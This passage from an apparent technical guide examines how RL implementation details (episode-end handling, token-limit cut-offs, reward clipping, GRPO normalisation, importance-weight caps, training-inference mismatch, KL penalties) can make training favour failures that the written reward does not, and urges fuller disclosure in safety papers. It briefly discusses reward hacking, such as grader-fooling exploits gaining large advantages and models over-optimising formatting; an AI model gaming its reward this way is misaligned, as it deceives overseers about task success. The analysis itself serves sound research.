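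How training handles the end of an episode can also bias agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that these algorithms usually assume a reward of 0 after an episode ends, often without stating it.

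Whether the agent prefers a reward of 0 depends on the formula for the other rewards. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it early.

Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight from the start through the middle to the goal. A second agent goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. A discriminator trained to tell the two apart gives D = ½ for the step from start to middle, ⅔ for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the first formula, base-10 logarithms and γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are

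expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The discriminator changes as the agent learns, so this calculation does not predict where training will end. But the problem remains even if the agent copies the expert perfectly. The discriminator then outputs ½ for both of the expert's steps, and the return is about 0.60 for the expert's path and at least 0.89 for the loop.

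The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so the agent earned the same positive reward for each step it survived. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. The positive reward formula failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations, on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible.

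Their own algorithm learns a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of assuming that reward is 0, and it succeeded on the arm task. It also uses a different formula for the other rewards, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of how it treats the ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) says that the method does not handle tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success.

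These failures are hard to classify as faults of either the reward or the algorithm. The reward as implemented ranks looping above the expert's behaviour, but only because of the value the code assigns after an episode ends. A paper that reports the reward formula without that value leaves out part of the reward.

### Answers that hit the token limit

A language model's answer normally ends when the model produces a stop token, but training code also cuts off answers that reach a token limit. GRPO has no critic to predict how a cut-off answer would have scored, so designers must choose how to treat it.

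*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much the treatment of cut-off answers changes the signal. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong can punish sound reasoning for being long. *Masking* leaves cut-off answers out of the loss. A third option, the soft length penalty, starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. The table applies each treatment to four invented answers.

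| Answer | Cut-offs scored as wrong | Cut-offs masked | Soft length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens | −1 | No direct update | −2 |

The soft penalty makes the written reward favour shorter answers. Masking could favour longer ones. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update makes the wrong ones less likely but leaves the cut-off ones alone, so a model might do better to keep writing until it is cut off than to give a wrong answer.

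Authors who mask cut-off answers also have to report whether those answers still count toward the group's average reward. Suppose three correct answers score 1 each and a fourth, which is cut off, scores −1. If the fourth counts, the average is 0.5 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 before any scaling. If it doesn't, the average is 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

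*DAPO* reports that masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%, and that adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The researchers added the techniques one on top of another, so the gains may depend on the order. The results table gives one score per configuration, with no spread across training seeds. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared both treatments with a new way of averaging the loss over answers of different lengths and found that the new method worked significantly better.

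A token limit can also shorten answers without any reward for brevity. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model previously trained with a 24,000-token limit and trained it further with a 4,000-token limit. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average answer shrank from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. Two methods that explicitly encouraged brevity, trained under the same limit, produced longer answers, averaging 4,004 and 4,127 tokens.

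The model probably came to prefer short answers because long correct ones stopped earning any reward. When Wang and colleagues cut the original model's longer answers to 4,000 tokens, about 29% of the correct ones failed the grader, mostly because they had lost just the final answer or the last few steps. A correct 5,000-token solution earns 1 without the limit and 0 with it, so scoring such solutions both ways would show readers where the preference comes from.

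The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the limit, because it compares the model before and after further training and has no matching run under a longer limit. Further training might have shortened the answers anyway, as it did in some of the experiments by Fatemi and colleagues. Biased advantage estimates and the way GRPO averages the loss can also change length. Wang and colleagues used only one base model, and they chose which checkpoint to report by a score that rewards both accuracy and brevity. Accuracy became unstable and declined later in training.

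This result still matters for papers that attribute shorter answers to a length penalty, or careless answers to a correctness reward. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's answers shrank from 4,860 to 1,515 tokens and its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. A reader who knew only the reward might conclude that it did not encourage careful reasoning.

### What to disclose

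A safety paper that attributes a failure to the reward should report:

- the step or token limit in training and in evaluation, any changes to it during training, and whether it belongs to the task;
- the share of episodes cut off at several points in training;
- the bootstrapping rule for terminations, cut-offs and batches that stop partway through an episode;
- whether the agent observes the remaining time;
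- the reward given to cut-off episodes, including any penalty or masking, and any reward assigned after a true end.

The share of cut-off episodes is easy to log and can rule out many of these explanations. If it stays near zero throughout training, mishandled cut-offs are unlikely to have caused the failure. A low share at the end of training is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned to keep its answers short will rarely reach the length limit.

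## Reporting reward and advantage normalisation

The learning algorithm rarely receives the rewards as a paper states them. Training code often clips them, divides them by a running measure of their size, or subtracts an average. Many policy-gradient algorithms then rescale the advantages. These steps usually make learning more stable, but some change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Which changes alter the best behaviour

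Dividing every reward by the same positive number divides every return by that number, so the ranking of behaviours by return stays the same. The scaling can still matter if the training objective includes a term that the code does not divide. For example, dividing the rewards by 10 makes SAC's bonus for varied actions count ten times as much relative to the task reward.

Adding a constant b to every reward adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes have the same length, or never end, every behaviour's return changes by the same amount. If lengths differ, a positive b favours long episodes and a negative b favours short ones.

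Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range, so a good outcome and a better one can receive the same reward. The table applies each change to Jueng's gridworld with the pit at +5 and a discount factor of 0.95, and includes an agent that paces back and forth forever.

| Change to every reward | Pit | Goal | Pacing | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 6.38 | −2.00 | Goal |
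| Divide by 10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.20 | Goal |
| Add 1 | 7.71 | 13.11 | 18.00 | Pacing |
| Subtract 1 | 0.29 | −0.35 | −22.00 | Pit |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −2.00 | Pit |
| Replace with its sign | −2.00 | −5.33 | −20.00 | Pit |

After clipping, the goal and the pit both pay 1, but the goal takes four more steps:

pit: 1 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.57

goal: 1 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.10

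The pit also gives the higher return without discounting, 0.7 against 0.3. The failure therefore scores higher under the clipped reward, though not under the written one. More exploration, the obvious remedy for the failure that Jueng observed, would not help an agent trained on these clipped rewards.

Clipping also affects the original gridworld, where the pit gives −10. Reaching the goal still has the highest return, but the return for falling into the pit rises from −8.86 to −1.14. This makes falling in better than pacing forever, as it was when the pit gave +5.

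"Reward clipping" can also mean replacing each reward with its sign, as Atari code often does. In a game that awards whole points, this gives the same result as clipping to [−1, 1]. In the gridworld, it turns each step's −0.1 into −1, and entering the pit then has a higher return than reaching the goal (−3.71 against −5.33), even when the pit's original reward is −10.

The order of the steps also matters. Dividing by 10 before clipping keeps the goal ranked first, because no reward exceeds 1 after the division, whereas clipping before dividing ranks the pit first.

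Subtracting the average reward can be just as harmful. Agents that walk straight into the +5 pit collect 4.7 in four steps, an average of 1.175 per step. Subtracting that average from every reward gives the pit a return of −0.36 and the goal −1.53, so the training objective would now favour a failure that began with poor exploration.

### Atari agents with and without clipping

Clipping became common through the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learned many Atari games with the same settings. Reward sizes vary so much between games that no single learning rate suits them all, and clipping narrows the range. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping also changes the objective, because the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but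 after clipping it counts the same as a pellet.

Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the targets that the network learns to predict. Its developers compared it on 57 games with a version of DQN that clipped rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipping treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more.

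Removing the clipping did not always raise the score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The agent trained with clipping ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 was partly responsible for the Pop-Art agent's lower score, because it made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Comparing the two strategies' returns with and without discounting would test this explanation.

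Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, relative to human play, was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34%. Reporting only the median would have hidden large changes in behaviour.

The comparison changes both the reward and the way the network learns. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* separates the two by training single agents on all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports these median scores, as a percentage of human performance:

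| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Without Pop-Art | about 60% | near 0% |

Unclipped rewards lowered the median only slightly once Pop-Art had corrected for their scale. Without Pop-Art, agents trained on them learned almost nothing, and an observer could easily have blamed the games' scoring. Clipping may also look safer in Atari than it is elsewhere. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that many of these games happen to suit an agent that collects as many rewards as it can, whatever their size.

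### Scales that move during training

The PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues studied divides rewards by a running measure of returns, which preserves the order of behaviours at any moment. But the code then clips the rewards at a fixed limit, even though their scale keeps changing.

With clipping, the same code and constants can favour different behaviours as the running measure changes. Suppose the code clips to between −10 and 10 in the gridworld with the pit at +5. When the running measure is 2, the goal's reward becomes 5 and the pit's becomes 2.5, so clipping has no effect and the goal has the higher return, 3.19 against 2.00. When the measure is 0.5, the goal's reward becomes 20 and is clipped to 10, while the pit's becomes 10 without clipping. The pit then has the higher return, 8.00 against 5.78.

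Changing the scale to suit one unusual reward also changes the critic's predictions for every other state, although nothing new has happened there. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by training a network to output whole numbers up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once in every 1,000 examples. When they rescaled the targets without correcting the network, its errors on the ordinary numbers jumped after each large one. Pop-Art avoids the jump by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

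### Adding 100 to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward cannot change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that it can still ruin training. They tested four algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination. Some tasks return the robot to a starting position, for example after a fall, but the code counts this as an ordinary step and rewards keep accumulating.

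For each combination, they calculated how far the trained agent's average reward exceeded that of random actions, and how much this margin changed when they added 100 to every reward. They subtracted the extra 100 before comparing. The margin shrank in 59 of the 60 combinations, with a median fall of about 50%. In about a dozen, it fell by more than 100%, which normally means the agent did worse than random actions. Wan and colleagues call the result catastrophic failure in almost all cases, although the margin fell by less than 20% in eight combinations.

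Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 had a similar but milder effect. The margin shrank in 53 of the 60 combinations, with a median fall of about 12%, though some falls were tiny. The main exception was Swimmer, where the margin rose by 709% for TD3, 685% for SAC and 68% for PPO, but fell by 89% for DDPG. The three gains fit the finding by Franceschetti and colleagues that a discount factor of 0.99 is too short-sighted for this task.

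Wan and colleagues explain both results by splitting the critic's prediction into two parts. The first part is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state. The second part differs between states, and only this part helps the agent choose actions. Adding 100 to each reward at γ = 0.99 raises the first part by 10,000. A 1% error in predicting that amount is 100, which can hide the differences between states. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the first part ten times as large.

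PPO normalised the advantages in every run, but adding 100 to the reward still reduced its margin on all 15 tasks. *Reward centring*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, completely removed the harm from the added constant and reduced the harm from the higher discount factor. However, when episodes vary in length, subtracting an average can change which behaviour is best, as it did in the gridworld.

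The critic's error would reveal these failures, but an intended-behaviour score would not, because the constant leaves the order of the behaviours unchanged. Raising the discount factor is a common test for short-sightedness, but these results suggest that it can mislead. A team might raise the factor to 0.999, see the failure get worse, and wrongly blame the reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

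For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, the original form of GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The table shows groups of eight in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Correct, without division | Wrong, without division |
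|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared differences over all eight answers. Code that divides their sum by seven instead gives +2.47 and −0.35 in the first row. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Its formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.

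The formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, so doubling every answer's reward or adding 100 to it makes almost no difference. The formula also discards information about how much the designers valued each behaviour. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and correct formatting earns an extra 0.1. If all eight answers are wrong and only one has the right format, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. On hard prompts, training therefore reinforces formatting as strongly as it would correctness. Cutting the format bonus to 0.01 would leave the advantage almost unchanged, though an observer might blame the bonus for being too large.

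Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied mathematics training in which models focused too much on format. They report using Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and add that with one update per batch it reduces to a plain policy gradient with the group's average subtracted. Readers can therefore rule out that division as the cause of the excessive focus on format.

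### Does the division favour easy and hard prompts?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. In the table, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.29 for the group with one correct answer and 8 for the evenly split group. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division narrows the relative gap between the two groups but does not reverse it, so the table does not support Verma's stronger claim that the formula gives very little weight to evenly split prompts.

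Dividing by the standard deviation can still change which policy is best. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Without the division, the update follows the gradient of p. In large groups, and leaving clipping aside, dividing by √(p(1 − p)) makes it follow the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which rises most steeply near 0 and 1. Suppose one policy answers each of two prompts correctly 57% of the time, while another answers the first correctly 100% of the time and the second 10%. The first policy has the higher average reward (0.57 against 0.55), but the second has the higher total under the transformed objective (3.79 against 3.42).

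The effect may be modest in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured it in training runs with groups of eight. When a prompt produced an update, the division multiplied the advantages by an average of 2.84 for hard prompts that the model failed to learn and 2.43 for easy ones. The prompts differed more in how often their groups contained both right and wrong answers, with the unlearned prompts contributing to an average of 2.14 updates per run and the easy ones to 5.26. Weak updates caused by the division therefore do not explain why the model failed to learn the hard prompts.

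### Long wrong answers

The original GRPO also averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so a token's weight in the update is the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token's weight is −0.001 when the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 when it has 10,000.

As with PPO, a weaker penalty per token does not by itself show that the model will write more. But when an answer is already bound to be wrong, and the model can either stop at 1,000 tokens or continue to 10,000, the update penalises stopping ten times as heavily as continuing, so continuing becomes more likely. When the answer is bound to be right, the same calculation favours stopping. If the model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones as it wrote them, and both had the same lengths, the two effects would cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to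 zero.

Length averaging matters because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took that as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the averaging. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by the answer's length and by the group's standard deviation. In code, it divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of the actual length.

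They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. The written reward was the same for both methods, so it cannot explain the difference. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

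Dividing by the standard deviation also seems to affect answer length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compared training with and without this division on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. With the division, answers lengthened faster and stayed longer, and the reward started out similar but then stalled. Training on only the negative advantages reproduced this pattern, while training on only the positive ones gave results similar to training without the division.

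All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined also divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. This length averaging is another possible cause of the long wrong answers that Fatemi and colleagues attribute to GAE.

### Replies to Dr. GRPO

*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to keep a reliable learning signal when rewards are rare. In the table above, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. A lone exploit that the grader mistakes for a correct answer gets the same increase.

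Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the methods as three treatments of the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. This is a useful summary of how the methods weight prompts, but it omits their differences in length averaging. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one in the same group. Each token in a group of long answers still gets less weight than each token in a group of short ones.

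Other evidence suggests that length averaging does not fully explain long answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked prompts that a model already answered correctly every time when training began. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, every advantage is 0, but the answers to these prompts still grew longer during GRPO training. Wu and colleagues propose that habits learned on hard prompts, such as writing "wait" and checking its work, spread to easy ones. Because their GRPO objective averaged over each answer's tokens, the averaging could have encouraged those habits on the hard prompts. However, answers also grew longer under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and uses no advantages.

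Readers can no longer tell from the name "GRPO" which averaging method a study used. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all tokens instead of using the original method of averaging within each answer.

### Recording each transformation

Authors who blame the reward should list every transformation in the order in which the code applies it, with its constants, and score the failure and the intended behaviour before and after each one. The step that reverses the order is then easy to find. For the gridworld with the pit at +5, a record might look like this:

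| Step | Constant | Pit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | – | 4.00 | 6.38 |
| Divide | 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Clip | −1 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Here, with clipping, the pit ranks above the goal. Widening the clipping range to between −3 and 3 would make the goal rank higher again without changing the written reward.

If a constant changes during training, authors should save its value at several points and repeat the calculation for each. They should also say whether "clipping" means limiting each reward to a range or taking its sign, and whether the published returns were measured before or after the transformations.

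For GRPO and its variants, the record needs a few more details:

- the number of answers per group;
- whether the code divides by a standard deviation, how it calculates it, and whether it does so within a group or across the whole batch;
- the constant that prevents division by zero;
- the treatment of groups in which all rewards are equal;
- whether the loss averages over each answer, over all tokens, or by a fixed constant.

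An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, so authors can log the groups that contain both the failure and the intended behaviour, then report each behaviour's average reward, advantage and weight per token. If the intended answers earn more reward but the update favours the failure, the cause lies in the normalisation or in a later step of the algorithm.

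## Reporting importance weights, clipping and KL penalties

How far each normalised advantage moves the policy depends on the importance weights, the limits on those weights, and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. All of these can favour a behaviour that the written reward does not.

### Learning from an older policy's data

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and many systems also collect episodes on separate machines whose copy of the policy lags behind. Suppose the mug robot's old policy chose the table 90% of the time and the sink 10%, while the current policy chooses each half the time. The old episodes have an average undiscounted return of 4.6, but the current policy's average is 7. Importance weights correct the difference. A table episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a sink episode gets 0.5/0.1, or 5:

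0.9 × 0.56 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 × 10 ≈ 2 + 5 = 7

This weighted average is right on average but noisy, because a few sink episodes supply most of the total. A batch of ten old episodes has a 35% chance of containing no trip to the sink, in which case the weighted average is 2.2. With two trips, it is 11.8. The *effective sample size* summarises this loss of information. Here it is 36% of the actual sample size, so ten old episodes are about as informative as 3.6 fresh ones.

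Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token's squared weight averages 1.001 and the tokens are independent, the squared weight of a 10,000-token answer averages about 22,000. Many language-model recipes therefore weight each token separately, which ignores how the policies differ on the earlier tokens.

Capping the weights reduces the noise but adds bias. With a cap of 2, the robot's weighted average becomes 2 + 0.1 × 2 × 10, or 4, and more data would not correct the bias.

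### What a cap does to the critic

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, worked out what the critic learns from capped weights. Their method, V-trace, multiplies each of the critic's one-step errors by the importance weight or by a cap c, whichever is smaller. If the critic can store a separate value for every state, it converges to the value of a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to

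min(c × old probability, current probability).

Suppose the old policy chose the table with probability 0.9 and the sink with probability 0.1, and the current policy reverses these probabilities. With a cap of 1, both minimums are 0.1, so the critic evaluates a policy that chooses each half the time. It predicts a return of 7, while the old policy averaged 4.6 and the current one averages 9.4. A cap of 3 gives 8.5, and only a cap of 9 or more gives the correct 9.4.

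The wrong prediction can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose the robot could also leave the mug on the kitchen counter for a reward of 8, and both policies do this too rarely to affect the averages. The true advantage of leaving it there is 8 − 9.4, or −1.4. If the critic predicts 7, the estimated advantage is +1, so those episodes raise the probability of leaving the mug on the counter when they should lower it.

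V-trace also caps the weights that carry errors back to earlier states. This second cap affects how fast the critic learns but not the value it converges to, so authors should say which cap they mean.

Espeholt and colleagues compared several off-policy corrections on five tasks in a 3D environment, with half of each batch drawn from stored experience. On a laser-tag task, agents scored an average of 34.5 with V-trace and 2.8 with no correction, under the same reward. These figures average the best three of 24 settings, so typical results were probably lower. Capping the importance weights at 1 worked better than capping them at 10 or 100, even though it adds more bias.

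### When PPO's clipping stops an update

PPO limits its weights in a different way. For an action with importance weight r and advantage A, it maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip replaces a value outside the limits with the nearest limit. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | r below 1 − ε | r within the limits | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
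| Positive | Raises the action's probability | Raises it | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the action's probability | Lowers it |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved past a limit in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the other way, the gradient remains, and for a negative advantage it grows with the importance weight r. On the first update from a fresh batch, every weight is 1 and clipping has no effect, so a study that makes only one update per batch can usually rule out clipping as a cause.

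Clipping does not keep the weights within the limits. With ε = 0.2, an action at r = 1.19 still has its full gradient, and one large update might take its ratio to 1.5. The action's gradient is then zero, so it does not bring the ratio back down, and updates for other actions can push the ratio higher because they share the same network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the upper limit "enforces" a maximum ratio, but its analysis includes a correction for tokens that exceed it. Clipping also did not stop successive policies from moving apart in the Humanoid runs by Engstrom and colleagues.

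The clipping limits restrict rare actions more than common ones. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 1% loses its gradient at 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. If every batch raised the rare action's probability exactly to the limit, reaching 50% would take 22 batches. Some recipes therefore raise only the upper limit. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an upper ε of 0.28, which would reduce this to 16 batches.

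Symmetric clipping limits can hold back an intended behaviour that starts out rare, such as checking an answer before giving it, while a common shortcut spreads quickly. A higher upper limit lets rare behaviours spread faster, including exploits. A reader who knows the limits and how often the starting model showed each behaviour can judge whether clipping is a plausible cause.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

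Language-model training usually relies on one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients. Both load the same model, but they add numbers in different orders and round the results, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. For example, in a number format that can store 2 and 3 but nothing in between, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2 if 2.5 rounds down. Researchers call this difference in probabilities the *training-inference mismatch*. Because of it, the answers are sampled from a slightly different distribution than the one used to compute gradients, even when the model's parameters are up to date.

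*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of the generator and trainer disagreeing in a mathematics answer. After "The problem states", the generator continued with "that", while the trainer gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. Such disagreements are rare, and the average gap is small.

To test whether the gap matters, the researchers wrote a generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. Using one seed, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used generator, and changed nothing else. The training reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, but with vLLM it rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. In GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. It fell to about 0.4 under both of the methods tested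 for using vLLM's answers, and under one of them it later collapsed to nearly zero. Two further seeds supported this result.

Qi and colleagues trace most of the gap to BF16, a number format that is less precise than FP16, although both use 16 bits. The next value after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one codebase and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping each token's weight raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Weighting whole answers and discarding those with a weight above 3 kept training stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95%. Switching to FP16 gave 99%.

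The mismatch grew before each collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also found that it changes during training, and controlled it by repeatedly halving the learning rate. But Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the part caused by rounding stayed roughly constant. Their runs lasted only 40 steps and were chosen to avoid collapse, so the findings may describe different stages of training.

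Not every mismatch does harm. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with a slightly less precise generator, and it did as well without a correction as with one. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks run. The uncorrected versions still ended slightly above their starting accuracy, and switching to FP16 made little difference to any of the three models.

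In the collapses above, the training reward fell. An agent that had found an exploit would normally keep its training reward high, so a falling reward suggests that the algorithm caused the collapse. But these studies measured reward and accuracy and did not classify the failures, so they do not show that a mismatch can produce behavior like deception or test tampering.

### How a constant reward can change the policy

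Marek and Ryabinin explain how a small mismatch can push training in a consistent direction. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, but the generator picks the first with probability 0.6. If one parameter controls the choice, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. The average update is

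0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1,

which makes the first token more likely. Marek and Ryabinin call this *drift*. If the generator favours that token again after each synchronisation, the drift continues.

Exact importance weights remove the drift. The weights are 0.5/0.6 and 0.5/0.4, or about 0.83 and 1.25, and the average update becomes 0.25 − 0.25, or 0. Capping the weights at 1 lowers the second weight to 1, and the average update becomes 0.25 − 0.2, or 0.05. Half of the drift returns, even though both tokens earn the same reward.

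Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, does not fully solve the problem. Drift returns whenever the expected reward partway through an answer is well above or below that average. Marek and Ryabinin propose *score centring*, which calculates the expected drift at each token and subtracts it.

Yu and colleagues show that the choice of cap can greatly affect accuracy. They trained one model on grade-school mathematics with three seeds per setting and tested it on five benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 28.9% before training, 31.0% after training with no correction, and 32.5% with exact weights. A cap of 2 gave 31.4%, but a cap of 1.13 gave 8.9%, with large differences between seeds. A cap of 1, which worked best for Espeholt and colleagues, gave 8.8%. Yu and colleagues' own method, which sets a tighter cap for tokens the trainer is more confident about, gave 34.8%. If a paper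 reports only that it used "truncated importance sampling", readers can't tell whether the correction was the kind that helps or the kind that sharply reduces accuracy.

The right correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle Countdown. One generator stored its numbers less precisely, and another kept the starting model's parameters for all 40 training steps. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date, more precise generator.

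| Correction | Less precise generator | Outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Weights capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

PPO had worked with outdated data in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which policy supplies the denominator of the clipped ratio, a detail that papers can easily omit. To separate rounding from outdated data, they had the trainer recompute each token's probability with the generator's parameters, so that any remaining gap comes from rounding.

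### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Many language-model recipes also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the *KL divergence*, the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which a learned reward is accurate, but slows training. They add that some recent recipes omit it when a rule checks the answers.

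The penalty is part of the training objective, so it can favour a behaviour simply because the starting model already did it. Suppose a share P of the starting model's answers show some behaviour, and each such answer earns a reward R. A model that always shows the behaviour has a KL divergence of at least −log P, so its best penalised return is

R + β log P.

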